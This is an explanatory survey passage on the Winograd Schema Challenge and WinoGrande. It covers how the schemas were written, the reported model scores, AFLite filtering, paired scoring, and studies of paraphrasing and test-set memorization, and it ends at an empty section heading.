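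The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who gave this example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about the two words could produce this switch. The strongest form of their claim was that anything that answers a series of such questions correctly is very probably thinking as people do. They preferred to defend the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people.

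### The conditions, and some rejects

The two parties in a schema must be of the same sort, such as two women or two objects, so that the pronoun could refer to either. The special word is the word or short phrase that differs between the schema's two versions. Both versions must read naturally, and an untrained adult should find both answers obvious.

Levesque and colleagues used several failed schemas to explain the other conditions. One was "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a system can ignore the rest of the sentence. Another was "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternative. Either vehicle could be going fast, but racecars and speed appear together in text so often that the association gives a strong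 hint. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solved the problem. They called a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would solve it.

A schema can also be too ambiguous. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" refers to Bill. If "jealous" is replaced with "pleased", "he" could refer to either man, since Frank may be happy for Bill.

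### What the twin sentences cancel

Any rule that ignores the special word, such as always picking the party mentioned last, gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair and so scores 50% on complete pairs. Levesque and colleagues planned to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, which gives the same score on average.

But cues that involve the special word survive. In the racecar schema, a program that counted how often each vehicle occurs near "fast" and near "slow" might well get both twins right without working out which vehicle passed the other. The only safeguard is the judgment of the schema's writer. In their retrospective, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues admit that the condition was vague, because nobody had specified which texts to count in, and Google's results depend on the user and change over time.

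### Why there are so few schemas

Levesque and colleagues expected about 100 schemas to take a week or two to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the published ones in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day. He produced about three an hour and did not get faster with practice.

According to the retrospective by Kocijan and colleagues, the main obstacle to writing schemas was that English restricts pronouns in ways that knowledge of the world can't override. Suppose a text says that Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and continues, "Her children are in elementary school." The children can only be Barbara's, yet readers take "her" to mean Ann and are then puzzled. Such problems are hard to fix when only a word or two can change between twins. Other attempts failed because of word associations. One promising candidate was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite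 foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish", but "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book".

The collection eventually reached 150 schemas, and its machine-readable version has 285 sentences. Many researchers report scores on only the first 273, a set known as WSC273, because the last 12 were added later and including them would make new results hard to compare with old ones. The collection has no training set because the challenge was for programs that could already resolve pronouns, and its creators saw no point in training a program specifically on schemas.

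Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, criticized WSC273 for its small size. A program that guesses has a 4% chance of scoring above 55% on 273 sentences, and among ten such programs, the chance that at least one does so is more than one in three. Kocijan and colleagues replied that even 100 sentences are plenty to distinguish a system at 50% from people at 95%. Both points are sound. For a score in the 60s, the margin of error on WSC273 is about six points either way, so the set can show a large advance but cannot rank two similar systems.

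### The only contest

Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, offered a $25,000 prize for a system that scored at least 90% and came close to human performance. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz explain in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that writing new schemas for regular contests would be too much work. They therefore used ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books, for a qualifying round and kept the schemas for the final. In one problem, Mrs. March dresses a baby "as tenderly as if it had been her own". These problems weren't paired as the schemas were, so sentence structure could give away the answer.

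The organizers chose the questions by testing candidate material on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*).

Four teams entered six systems in the contest, held in New York in July 2016. No system scored above 48.3% on the 60 questions that day. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report that unexpected punctuation in the input files had disrupted the three systems entered by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. On corrected files, two of them scored 58.3%, the best result of the contest. Random answers would have scored 44%, Charles Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum in *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. That figure is below 50% presumably because some questions had more than two possible answers.

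Nobody qualified for the final. The organizers planned another contest for 2018, but the sponsor withdrew and the 2016 contest remained the only one.

### From 53% to 90%

Progress on WSC273 came soon afterward. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, collected the scores.

| Date | Method | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Liu's contest method, a neural network trained partly on causes and effects | 52.8% |
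| 2018 | Knowledge Hunter, which applies rules to web search results | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | 14 language models comparing the two readings | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, comparing the two readings | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on similar problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training built from a knowledge base | 75.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |

People scored 92% on 143 of the schemas in a 2015 study.

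Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced the comparison of readings. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, which gives "the trophy is too big" and "the suitcase is too big", and let a language model estimate which sentence is more probable. They tried two scores:

full score = P(the whole sentence with the candidate in place)

partial score = P(the words after the candidate, given everything up to and including it)

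The full score is the partial score multiplied by two other probabilities: that of the words before the pronoun, which is the same for both candidates, and that of the candidate given those words. In an invented example, a model reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because" and gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.05 and "the trophy" 0.02. It gives "is too big" a probability of 0.004 after "the suitcase" and 0.006 after "the trophy". The full score favors the suitcase, by 0.00020 to 0.00012, only because the model gave "the suitcase" a higher probability than "the trophy". The partial score leaves out the candidate's probability and correctly favors the trophy. When the special word comes after the pronoun, the model's preference for one candidate is the same in both twins, so it is the kind of cue that twins are meant to cancel.

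The partial score usually worked better. The largest GPT-2 model that Trichelair and colleagues tested got 69.2% with it and 64.5% with the full score.

Four of Trinh and Le's 14 models were trained on almost a million web documents, chosen because their wording overlapped most with the test questions. The documents did not supply the answers, but one model trained on them scored 62.6% alone, almost as much as all 14 together.

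Trinh and Le concluded that their system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge" after finding that, in 97 of 133 cases, the special word was among the two words that contributed most to the system's choice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because often only a few words follow the pronoun ("is too big" is three), so two picks will often include the special word by chance. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), a short commentary, rejected the conclusion and argued that data-driven methods can't be serious models of commonsense reasoning.

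The next advance was to train on similar problems. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, hid the pronoun and had BERT estimate how well each candidate would fill the gap. Unlike Trinh and Le's models, BERT uses the words on both sides. They fine-tuned it on about 1,300 pronoun problems that resemble schemas but need not be Google-proof, after removing six that reappear in WSC273. For each problem, training reduced this quantity:

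loss = −log P(right) + α × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β)

The first term falls as the right candidate becomes more probable. The second adds a penalty, weighted by α, unless the right candidate beats the wrong one by a margin β.

This raised BERT's score from 61.9% to 71.4%. Training first on 2.4 million problems generated automatically from Wikipedia brought it to 72.5%, or three more sentences correct. The Wikipedia problems alone made no difference. Training on the pronoun problems also raised the score of OpenAI's first GPT, from 55.3% to 67.4%.

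The training problems came in pairs, which seems to have helped. BERT scored 66.3% when the team trained it on one sentence from every pair, and 70.3% when they trained it on the same number of sentences in complete pairs. This may be because complete pairs leave a model less to gain from cues outside the special word, but the difference is only 11 test sentences.

The last jump, to 90.1%, came when WinoGrande introduced a crowd-written set of about 44,000 similar problems and used it to fine-tune RoBERTa. Both the model and the training data were new, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

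### How much 37 flawed sentences can explain

Trichelair and colleagues checked how many of the 273 sentences were Google-proof. Three annotators saw only the two candidates and the clause with the pronoun, much like a partial-input baseline. In one sentence, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs but not trees, so the clause is enough to identify the roof as the answer. All three found such an association in 37 sentences, or 13.6% of the set.

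The team also swapped the candidates in the 131 sentences where the result still made sense. In one, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open". Swapping the names changes the right answer, but a model that picks "Emma" only because of the name will give the same answer both times. The consistency score is the share of these sentences on which the model's answer changes.

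| | 14 language models | GPT-2 | BERT | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 273 sentences | 63.7% | 69.2% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| 37 associative sentences | 83.8% | 91.9% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Other 236 sentences | 60.6% | 65.7% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| 131 swappable sentences, original | 63.4% | 67.9% | 59.5% | 73.2% |
| The same, candidates swapped | 53.4% | 61.8% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| Consistency | 44.3% | 63.4% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
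| Right on both versions | 31% | 47% | 31% | 50% |

The BERT figures come from the 2019 study by Kocijan and colleagues. The last row follows from the three above it, because a model that keeps its answer after the swap is right on exactly one version.

Trichelair and colleagues concluded that problems with the test explained most of the recent gains, but the associative sentences explain only part of them. Together, the 14 language models got 174 sentences right, 37.5 more than expected from guessing. They got 31 of the 37 associative sentences right, 12.5 more than expected, so these sentences accounted for a third of the models' margin over guessing. For the fine-tuned BERT, they accounted for 15%.

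The associative sentences matter even less to the later rise. A system that solved all 37 and guessed on the rest would score 57%. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, or 246 right answers, which is 72 more than the earlier system of 14 language models. At most six of those 72 can be associative sentences, because the earlier system missed only six of them.

This calculation covers only associations that three people all noticed. Models may pick up weaker ones, or ones that involve whole phrases. The retrospective by Kocijan and colleagues gives the example of a man who sells his house, buys another and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. In a 2021 Google search, the result count was 481,000 for moving out of "his old house" and two for "his new house".

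The swapped sentences are stronger evidence against the 14 language models. The models got both versions right for only 31% of the sentences, when independent guesses would get 25%. Their drop in accuracy from 63.4% to 53.4% is weaker evidence. They got 43 sentences right only in the original version and 30 only after the swap, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

High consistency doesn't prove understanding either. Knowledge Hunter ignores the candidates' names, so swapping them hardly affects it. Its consistency was 90%, but it was right on only 59% of the swappable sentences. The fine-tuned BERT was considerably more accurate but less consistent.

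### The verdict of the test's creators

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped launch the challenge, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In the January 2023 version, they concede that several colleagues had predicted the outcome. Douglas Hofstadter, also a cognitive scientist, emailed Davis in February 2011 to predict that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. He thought that Winograd's sentence was a great example but only one of thousands of types, and that treating it as the crux of the matter was misleading. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when the BERT system reached 72.5%.

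The retrospective's verdict is that success on the schemas was not a surrogate for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. The test was easy for people and easy to mark, as its creators had wanted, but it did not adequately measure common sense. They draw four lessons:

- Researchers should be cautious about proxy problems. The creators had assumed that a system able to solve schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in general, without a solid argument for either step.
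- A machine may do a task by a different method from the one people use. People seem to need commonsense knowledge to resolve these pronouns, but it was a mistake to infer that a computer must need it too.
- A test set should cover as much of its target as possible. Only one schema involves reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs, none raises ethical questions, and hardly any touch on crafts or farming.
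- Tests that are easy to mark are often not definitive. Some researchers had wanted systems to explain their answers, but the organizers saw no clear way to grade explanations.

### Bad items or the wrong task?

The retrospective offers two explanations for the models' success. One is that the items and the scoring were flawed, for which it cites a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, who used paired scoring and blamed lax evaluation, remaining artifacts and leakage from large training sets. If they are right, stricter scoring and cleaner, unseen schemas should lower scores. The other explanation is the second lesson, that resolving the pronouns never required the intended reasoning. If so, a model could solve even perfect schemas without common sense, and researchers would need a different kind of test.

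WNLI, a version of the challenge written as NLI questions, provides some evidence that the first explanation, leaked test sentences, is not enough on its own. Its test items came from unpublished schemas, so models could not have memorized them. One system reached 89.0% in June 2019, and Google's T5 later reached 94.5%, compared with 96% for people and 65% for always giving the most common answer. However, the new items could still contain word associations, and not all of them had twins.

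The second explanation is harder to test. Kocijan and colleagues point out that models that could choose the right referent often could not pick out the correct explanation for it. They also cite nonsensical answers from language models, including failures of GPT-3 that Marcus and Davis described in 2020. These findings apply to models available by the end of 2022 and can't be carried over to the much more capable models that followed. Failure on another task also doesn't show how a model solved the schemas.

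### The case for taking the scores at face value

The original proposal allowed a more favorable reading. Levesque and colleagues called the challenge "agnostic" about methods and said that if statistics over large bodies of text worked better than hand-coded knowledge, "so be it". But they added that statistics without any world knowledge or reasoning would go against the spirit of the test. In 2016, well before any system succeeded, Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing winner would have shown "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge" of the kind people use every day.

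On this view, a system that handles both "too big" and "too small" correctly has some grasp of how objects fit into containers, regardless of how it learned this. Kocijan and colleagues say in their 2020 review that the success of neural networks falsified the proposal's prediction that "clever tricks" with words would not work. But that follows only if the networks were using tricks, which is disputed.

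The best reply in the retrospective is that a fine-tuned model may "know" that small objects fit into large containers when it resolves a pronoun, yet be unable to use that fact for anything else. The dispute is then only about how widely the model can apply the fact. More pronoun questions can't settle this, but testing whether the model can use the same fact in a story or a plan might.

The favorable reading also requires a model to get both twins right. The models of early 2019 gave it little support, since even the fine-tuned BERT got both versions right for only half the swappable sentences. But in November, RoBERTa made only 27 errors on a set made up almost entirely of twins, about 136 pairs, so it must have answered both sentences correctly in roughly 80% of the pairs or more. A rule that ignores the special word could not get both sentences right in any pair.

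## WinoGrande and the removal of predictable items, from 2019

RoBERTa reached 90.1% on the original schemas after training on data from WinoGrande, a collection about 160 times as large. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, who built the collection, were wary of that score. In *WINOGRANDE* (2019), they asked whether models had acquired common sense or whether researchers were overestimating them because the tests contained accidental cues. They thought people could hardly write such problems without including cues, so they used a program to look for cues in the written items.

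### Twin sentences around a topic word

Ernest Davis had written roughly three schemas an hour. The WinoGrande team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. Inventing twins from nothing tires writers and leads them to repeat themselves, so each worker got a random WikiHow article and picked a word from it, other than a function word such as "the" or "of", that both sentences had to contain. In pilot runs, requiring a word from the article made the topics much more varied.

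The sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twin sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, and others were about two objects. In the finished dataset, a blank replaces the pronoun, and the system chooses which of two candidates fills it.

The workers produced 77,000 questions, or about 38,000 pairs. Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one candidate was clearly more plausible, and the words near the blank were not enough to answer it. About 53,000 questions passed.

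As with SNLI, checking items one at a time could not reveal patterns that run across thousands of sentences.

### AFLite, step by step

SWAG's filtering loop replaced weak wrong endings with better ones from a large pool of machine-written endings. WinoGrande had no such pool, so its filter, AFLite, only deletes items. It is "lite" because it trains a large model once, at the start, and then uses very simple classifiers.

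1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 of the items, using another 1,000 to check its progress, and then throw these 6,000 away.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 items into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the item. The embeddings never change after this step.
3. Draw 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. It adds up the numbers with learned weights to predict whether the first or the second candidate is right.
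4. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the items it did not train on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws until 64 classifiers have made their predictions.
6. Give each item a score: its correct held-out predictions ÷ all its held-out predictions.
7. Delete the items that score at least 0.75, starting with the highest and stopping at 500.
8. Go back to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 items or when no more than 10,000 remain.

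In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 items, so a typical item gets about 50 held-out predictions from the 64 classifiers. An item with 40 correct predictions out of 50 scores 0.80 and may be removed, depending on how many others score higher, while an item with 35 correct scores 0.70 and stays at least until the next round.

The filter left 12,282 items, which takes about 70 rounds when removing 500 items a round. The scores get noisier as the rounds go on. Near the end, each classifier trains on most of the remaining items, so a typical item gets only about 12 held-out predictions. Nine correct predictions are enough to delete it, so some of the late deletions were probably due to chance.

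### The pattern it caught

In one of the deleted pairs, a monkey loved playing with some balls but ignored some blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, and "ignored" and "dull" are both negative. A system can get both sentences right by choosing the object whose verb matches the last word in tone. In another deleted pair, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is weak in one sentence and strong in the other.

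Using twin sentences does not prevent this rule from working, because the rule depends on the special word, which differs between the twins. In one pair that survived the filter, Robert wakes up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school". The other sentence has "more" instead of "less". Neither waking time is positive or negative, so tone does not help identify who "he" is.

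Sakaguchi and colleagues count the tone rule as a dataset-specific bias. This is debatable in the monkey example, since people also expect someone who finds a thing exciting to love it. But solving thousands of items this way would show only that a system can tell positive words from negative ones.

Counting words does not reveal the pattern, because no single word favors the first or the second candidate. The team tried a filter based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the statistic that had exposed the cues in SNLI. The filter added up how strongly each twin's words were associated with the first candidate, and kept the pairs whose two totals were close.

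To compare the filters, the team reduced each embedding to one number and made two histograms, one of the items whose first candidate was right and one of the items whose second was. They measured how far apart the histograms were with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all bins of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the shares of the two groups that fall in a given bin. Identical histograms give zero. In a hypothetical case with two bins, a 90–10 split in one group and 10–90 in the other give 1.76, while 60–40 and 40–60 give 0.08.

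| Items | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.53 |
| Random subset | 2.51 |
| After the PMI filter | 2.42 |
| After AFLite | 0.12 |

The fall to 0.12 shows that AFLite removed what separated the answers in these particular embeddings, but another model's embeddings might still separate them. The RoBERTa model that produced the embeddings had also been trained on 5,000 items of the same task, so an item could be easy to predict either because it contained a cue or because RoBERTa had learned to solve it properly. Critics have since emphasized this ambiguity.

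### People at 94%, RoBERTa at 79%

Sakaguchi and colleagues split the 12,282 items left after filtering into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They then put about 31,700 of the removed items back into the training set, which brought it to 40,938. Only the development and test sets consist entirely of items that passed the filter.

| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
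| People (majority of three workers) | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa | 79.1% |
| BERT | 64.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on older pronoun problems | 58.9% |
| BERT, words near the blank only | 51.9% |
| Language models comparing the two readings | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, words near the blank only | 50.0% |
| Knowledge Hunter (web search) | 49.6% |

The "words near the blank" rows are partial-input baselines, in which the model trains only on the text from two words before the blank to the end of the sentence, such as "because the ___ is too large". RoBERTa keeps none of its above-chance accuracy with this input, compared with about two thirds for the hypothesis-only baseline on SNLI.

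This is good evidence that the words near the blank seldom reveal the answer, but it provides little information about other cues. For example, the tone rule links the end of the sentence to verbs near the beginning. This baseline's input excludes those verbs, so it would have missed the pattern that AFLite found.

WinoGrande was also harder than the original schemas for models with the same training. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the older set of pronoun problems scored 83.1% on the original schemas but 58.9% on WinoGrande. The jump to 90.1% on the original schemas came partly from the change of model. BERT had scored about 72% after training on the older problems, so switching to RoBERTa added about 11 points and changing the training data added another 7.

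Fine-tuning on WinoGrande also raised RoBERTa's scores on other tests. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, RoBERTa scored 86.4% after training on COPA's own examples and 90.6% when it was trained on WinoGrande first. COPA's questions look different from WinoGrande's, so Sakaguchi and colleagues thought some common sense might have carried over. But they warned that the older tests might share cues with WinoGrande's training data, and did not determine how much of the improvement came from each.

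### Training on the filtered items alone

According to a footnote in the WinoGrande study, BERT and RoBERTa both stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered training items.

| RoBERTa's training items | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160, drawn from the full training set | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 (all) | 79.1% |
| 9,248, filtered items only | about 50% |

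RoBERTa scored about 75% when its training items included ones AFLite had deleted, but learned nothing from roughly the same amount of data without them. Deleted items make up about 77% of the full training set, so the sample of 10,234 items drawn from it contained about 7,900 of them.

RoBERTa therefore learned something from the deleted items that also worked on the items the filter kept. It may have learned a cue, if a weaker version of the deleted pattern survived in the test set, or it may have learned the task itself, since easy examples can make a task easier to learn. The result in the footnote is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't show that the kept items lack a usable pattern, because fine-tuning on a small, hard dataset sometimes fails altogether, as it did in five of Niven and Kao's 20 runs with BERT.

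Sakaguchi and colleagues extended the learning curve to estimate that a model would need more than 118,000 training items to match people. Like the HellaSwag forecast, this estimate assumed that models would stay the same.

### Scoring twins together

AFLite scored each sentence separately, so it often deleted one twin and kept the other. About a third of the 12,282 items that remained have no twin, so they lack the protection that complete pairs give against rules that ignore the special word.

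Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, restored this protection and made it stricter. They gave a point only when a model answered both twins correctly:

pair score = the lower of the two sentence scores, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Independent guesses get both twins right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single twin. A system that always picks the same candidate for both twins scores zero.

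They retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it only on complete pairs, which left 136 pairs of original schemas and 284 pairs from WinoGrande's development set. On the original schemas, its accuracy was 89.7% for single sentences and 79.4% for pairs. On WinoGrande, it was 71.5% and 58.5%.

A drop is inevitable because the pair score can never be higher than the sentence score, but the two scores together show how the model erred. On the original schemas, RoBERTa made 28 errors, each in a different pair, so in those pairs it gave the same answer to both twins, as if the special word had not changed. On WinoGrande, it solved 166 pairs, gave the same answer to both twins in 74, and got both wrong in 44. Ignoring the special word would not explain those 44 pairs, which may reflect misleading cues or badly written items.

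Restricting the test to pairs also lowered RoBERTa's sentence score, from 78.3% on the whole development set to 71.5%. This means that it got about 84% of the unpaired sentences right. Elazar and colleagues suspect that some of the unpaired sentences contain artifacts. The gap is odd, because AFLite's classifiers had failed to predict the unpaired sentences reliably.

### Sentences with pieces missing

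Elazar and colleagues also removed parts of the sentences so that nobody should be able to solve them. In one version they deleted both candidates, which leaves "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". RoBERTa still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. "Non-associative" in the table refers to the original schemas without the 37 that Trichelair and colleagues had flagged for word associations.

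| What RoBERTa saw | Original schemas, sentences / pairs | Non-associative schemas, sentences / pairs | WinoGrande, sentences / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7 / 79.4% | 89.5 / 79.1% | 71.5 / 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7 / 40.4% | 58.1 / 34.4% | 53.1 / 31.1% |
| Part with the pronoun only | 64.9 / 33.9% | 59.9 / 25.0% | 53.1 / 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50 / 25% | 50 / 25% | 50 / 25% |

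When given only the part with the pronoun, the model keeps about 37% of its above-chance accuracy on the original schemas ((64.9 − 50) ÷ (89.7 − 50)) and about 14% on WinoGrande ((53.1 − 50) ÷ (71.5 − 50)). Elazar and colleagues concluded that the expert-written schemas contain many artifacts and that WinoGrande contains far fewer, presumably because of AFLite.

The comparison is fair in that it used the same RoBERTa model for both tests, but that model had been trained on full sentences. A model trained on the fragments might have found more cues in either set. The pair scores also depend on how the model's answer is computed. When the researchers used RoBERTa's original word-prediction layer instead of a new classifier, the score on pairs of original schemas dropped from 40.4% to 29.8% when they deleted the candidates, and from 33.9% to 22.3% when they kept only the part containing the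 pronoun. The sentence scores stayed near 60%.

Some of the success on damaged schemas may come from memorization. RoBERTa solved the trophy pair in both damaged versions, although a trophy is no more likely than a suitcase to be too large. This example appears in many articles about the challenge. Elazar and colleagues found it on three websites, two of them in a web collection that RoBERTa reportedly trained on.

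### Testing models before fine-tuning

A schema can depend on a fact such as "steel is hard", and there are far too many such facts for any training set to cover. Elazar and colleagues therefore argued that a model should get its common sense from pre-training, and that fine-tuning should teach it only the format of the questions. A WinoGrande training item about a steel property and a wooden one could teach a model the fact it needs for an original Winograd schema about a steel ball crashing through a table.

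To measure what pre-training alone provides, they replaced the pronoun with the right candidate, hid the special word, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the twins' two special words. After "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too", the model should give "large" a higher probability than "small". If the pronoun is replaced with "the brown suitcase" instead, "small" should get the higher probability.

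Hiding the candidates would have been less fair, because models break rarer words into pieces. "Suitcase" might leave two gaps and "trophy" one, and the number of gaps would influence the model's choice. The new test could use only sentences whose special words were a single piece each, which left 226 original sentences and 354 from WinoGrande.

| Model, without fine-tuning | Original schemas, sentences / pairs | WinoGrande, sentences / pairs |
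|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 61.4 / 23.9% | 55.6 / 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 73.9 / 47.8% | 54.9 / 12.5% |
| ALBERT-XXLarge (a variant of BERT) | 78.8 / 57.6% | 58.7 / 20.8% |
| Guessing | 50 / 25% | 50 / 25% |

ALBERT solved 57.6% of the pairs in the original schemas, which is clearly better than chance, yet "Back to Square One" concludes that all the models perform randomly. Elazar and colleagues set ALBERT's score aside because of the artifacts they had found. But ALBERT also solved 54.8% of the non-associative pairs, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa solved at most 34.4% of those when it saw damaged sentences. Cues in the damaged sentences therefore probably don't fully explain ALBERT's performance, although memory of published schemas might.

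Even on WinoGrande, ALBERT's answers were not random. Random guesses would get both twins right about as often as both wrong, but ALBERT got both right in 20.8% of pairs and both wrong in 3.5%. The share with both wrong is 100% − 2 × the sentence score + the pair score. In the other 76% of pairs, ALBERT preferred the same special word in both sentences.

A model can do this even when its probabilities reflect something about the objects. In an invented example, a model gives "large" a probability of 50% and "small" 10% after "the trophy is too", and 30% and 20% after "the suitcase is too". Changing the object moves the probabilities in the right direction, but "large" is more probable both times because it fits the rest of the sentence so well. Single-word preferences of this kind had also distorted Trinh and Le's full score.

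Elazar and colleagues tried to show that their format was not unusually hard by fine-tuning RoBERTa on each format. It solved 65.0% of the pairs in the new format and 55.9% in the ordinary one. This does not settle how the formats compare without fine-tuning. The researchers also mention that some WinoGrande sentences are unnatural, such as "The ___ property was harder", and that fine-tuning may partly help models get used to odd English.

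Their learning curves fit more than one explanation as well. ALBERT solved 17% of WinoGrande pairs with no fine-tuning, 53% after 2,000 training sentences and 64% after 16,000. The slow climb at the end supports their view that training data is a poor way to acquire common sense. The fast start suggests that ALBERT already had some of the knowledge and needed examples to use it, a possibility they raise themselves. (With the word-prediction layer, ALBERT was still at 35% after 2,000 sentences, so the fast start depends on the method.)

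### Scores since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with a few worked examples in its prompt. It still leads the 21 models on LLM Stats' *Winogrande Leaderboard*, ahead of Cohere's Command R+ at 85.4%, but the list is incomplete. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev scored 91.4% on the whole development set, give or take about 1.5 points, which is close to the 94.1% that people scored on the same items.

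Researchers now mostly use WinoGrande as one test among many. *General Decision Models* (2026) includes 200 WinoGrande items in a comparison of models ranging from small open ones to GPT-6-Sol. At an accuracy near 90%, 200 items give a margin of error of about four points either way, which is too wide to rank the best systems.

A high WinoGrande score doesn't settle whether a model used common sense or exploited statistical biases. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects to the benchmark as a measure of general intelligence because nothing guarantees that its problems require common sense or that models can't solve them using such biases.

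### The same problems in other words

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still solve the development items when each sentence was reworded to put the blank at the end. Five language models rewrote each sentence, and the researchers chose the best version by hand, correcting 433 of the chosen versions. They also dropped 82 of the 1,267 original items for faults such as bad grammar or obvious word associations, which suggests that flawed items cause a few of the errors models make on the original set.

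| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases. Gevers and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on artifacts or memory instead of reasoning, and that AFLite's protection may no longer work for large language models.

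However, they acknowledge that the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, they used Trinh and Le's partial score, which depends on the words after the candidate. When the blank comes last, no words follow it, so they had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves. This brings back the bias toward one name or object, which the partial score excludes, and GPT-2 had done worse on the original schemas when the score included that bias. Moving the blank to the end also made some of the paraphrases stilted.

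The scoring method strongly affects these models' results. Gemma 2 27B got 66% on the original items in this study, less than the smaller Gemma 2 model, while its developers report 83.7%. Gevers and colleagues plan a third version that rewords the sentences without moving the blank, which would separate the effect of rewording from that of moving the blank. Until then, the drop is weak evidence that the models depended on the original wording.

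Their tests of memorization are more informative. They searched for the development items in two public collections of training text. The Pile, which the Pythia models trained on, had none of them, yet the largest Pythia dropped from 63% on the originals to 52% on the paraphrases. RedPajama, which stood in for the training data of the first Llama models, had 22 of the items, mostly quoted in academic papers. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those 22, though that is too few items to rule out a moderate advantage. Exact copies therefore can't explain most of the drop. The search would have missed reworded copies and anything in the models' later training.

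RedPajama contains about 58% of the original Winograd schemas. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased 100 of these schemas and 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public. After paraphrasing, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 88% to 66% on the schemas and from 79% to 70% on the test items. The change of scoring affected both sets, so the larger drop on the schemas may well reflect memorization, although samples of 100 are small.

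### Planting the test items on purpose

Searching existing training data can only show that a model might have memorized an item. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models with one and eight billion parameters and inserted test items from several benchmarks into the training text, some as many as 256 times. They added some WinoGrande items as plain sentences with the right answer filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions.

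The models learned the planted items but got no better at the task. They did worse on the twins of planted sentences than on unrelated sentences. A model that has memorized "the trophy" as the answer to one sentence tends to repeat that answer for a nearly identical sentence where it is wrong. The answers also did not carry over to another format. For items planted as multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the fill-in version fell as the number of copies increased.

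Paired scoring would therefore give little or no credit for memorizing only one twin. It doesn't help when a model has memorized both, and it can't be applied to the one-third of WinoGrande's filtered items that lost their twins.

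## Does filtering make a better test? The dispute from 2020

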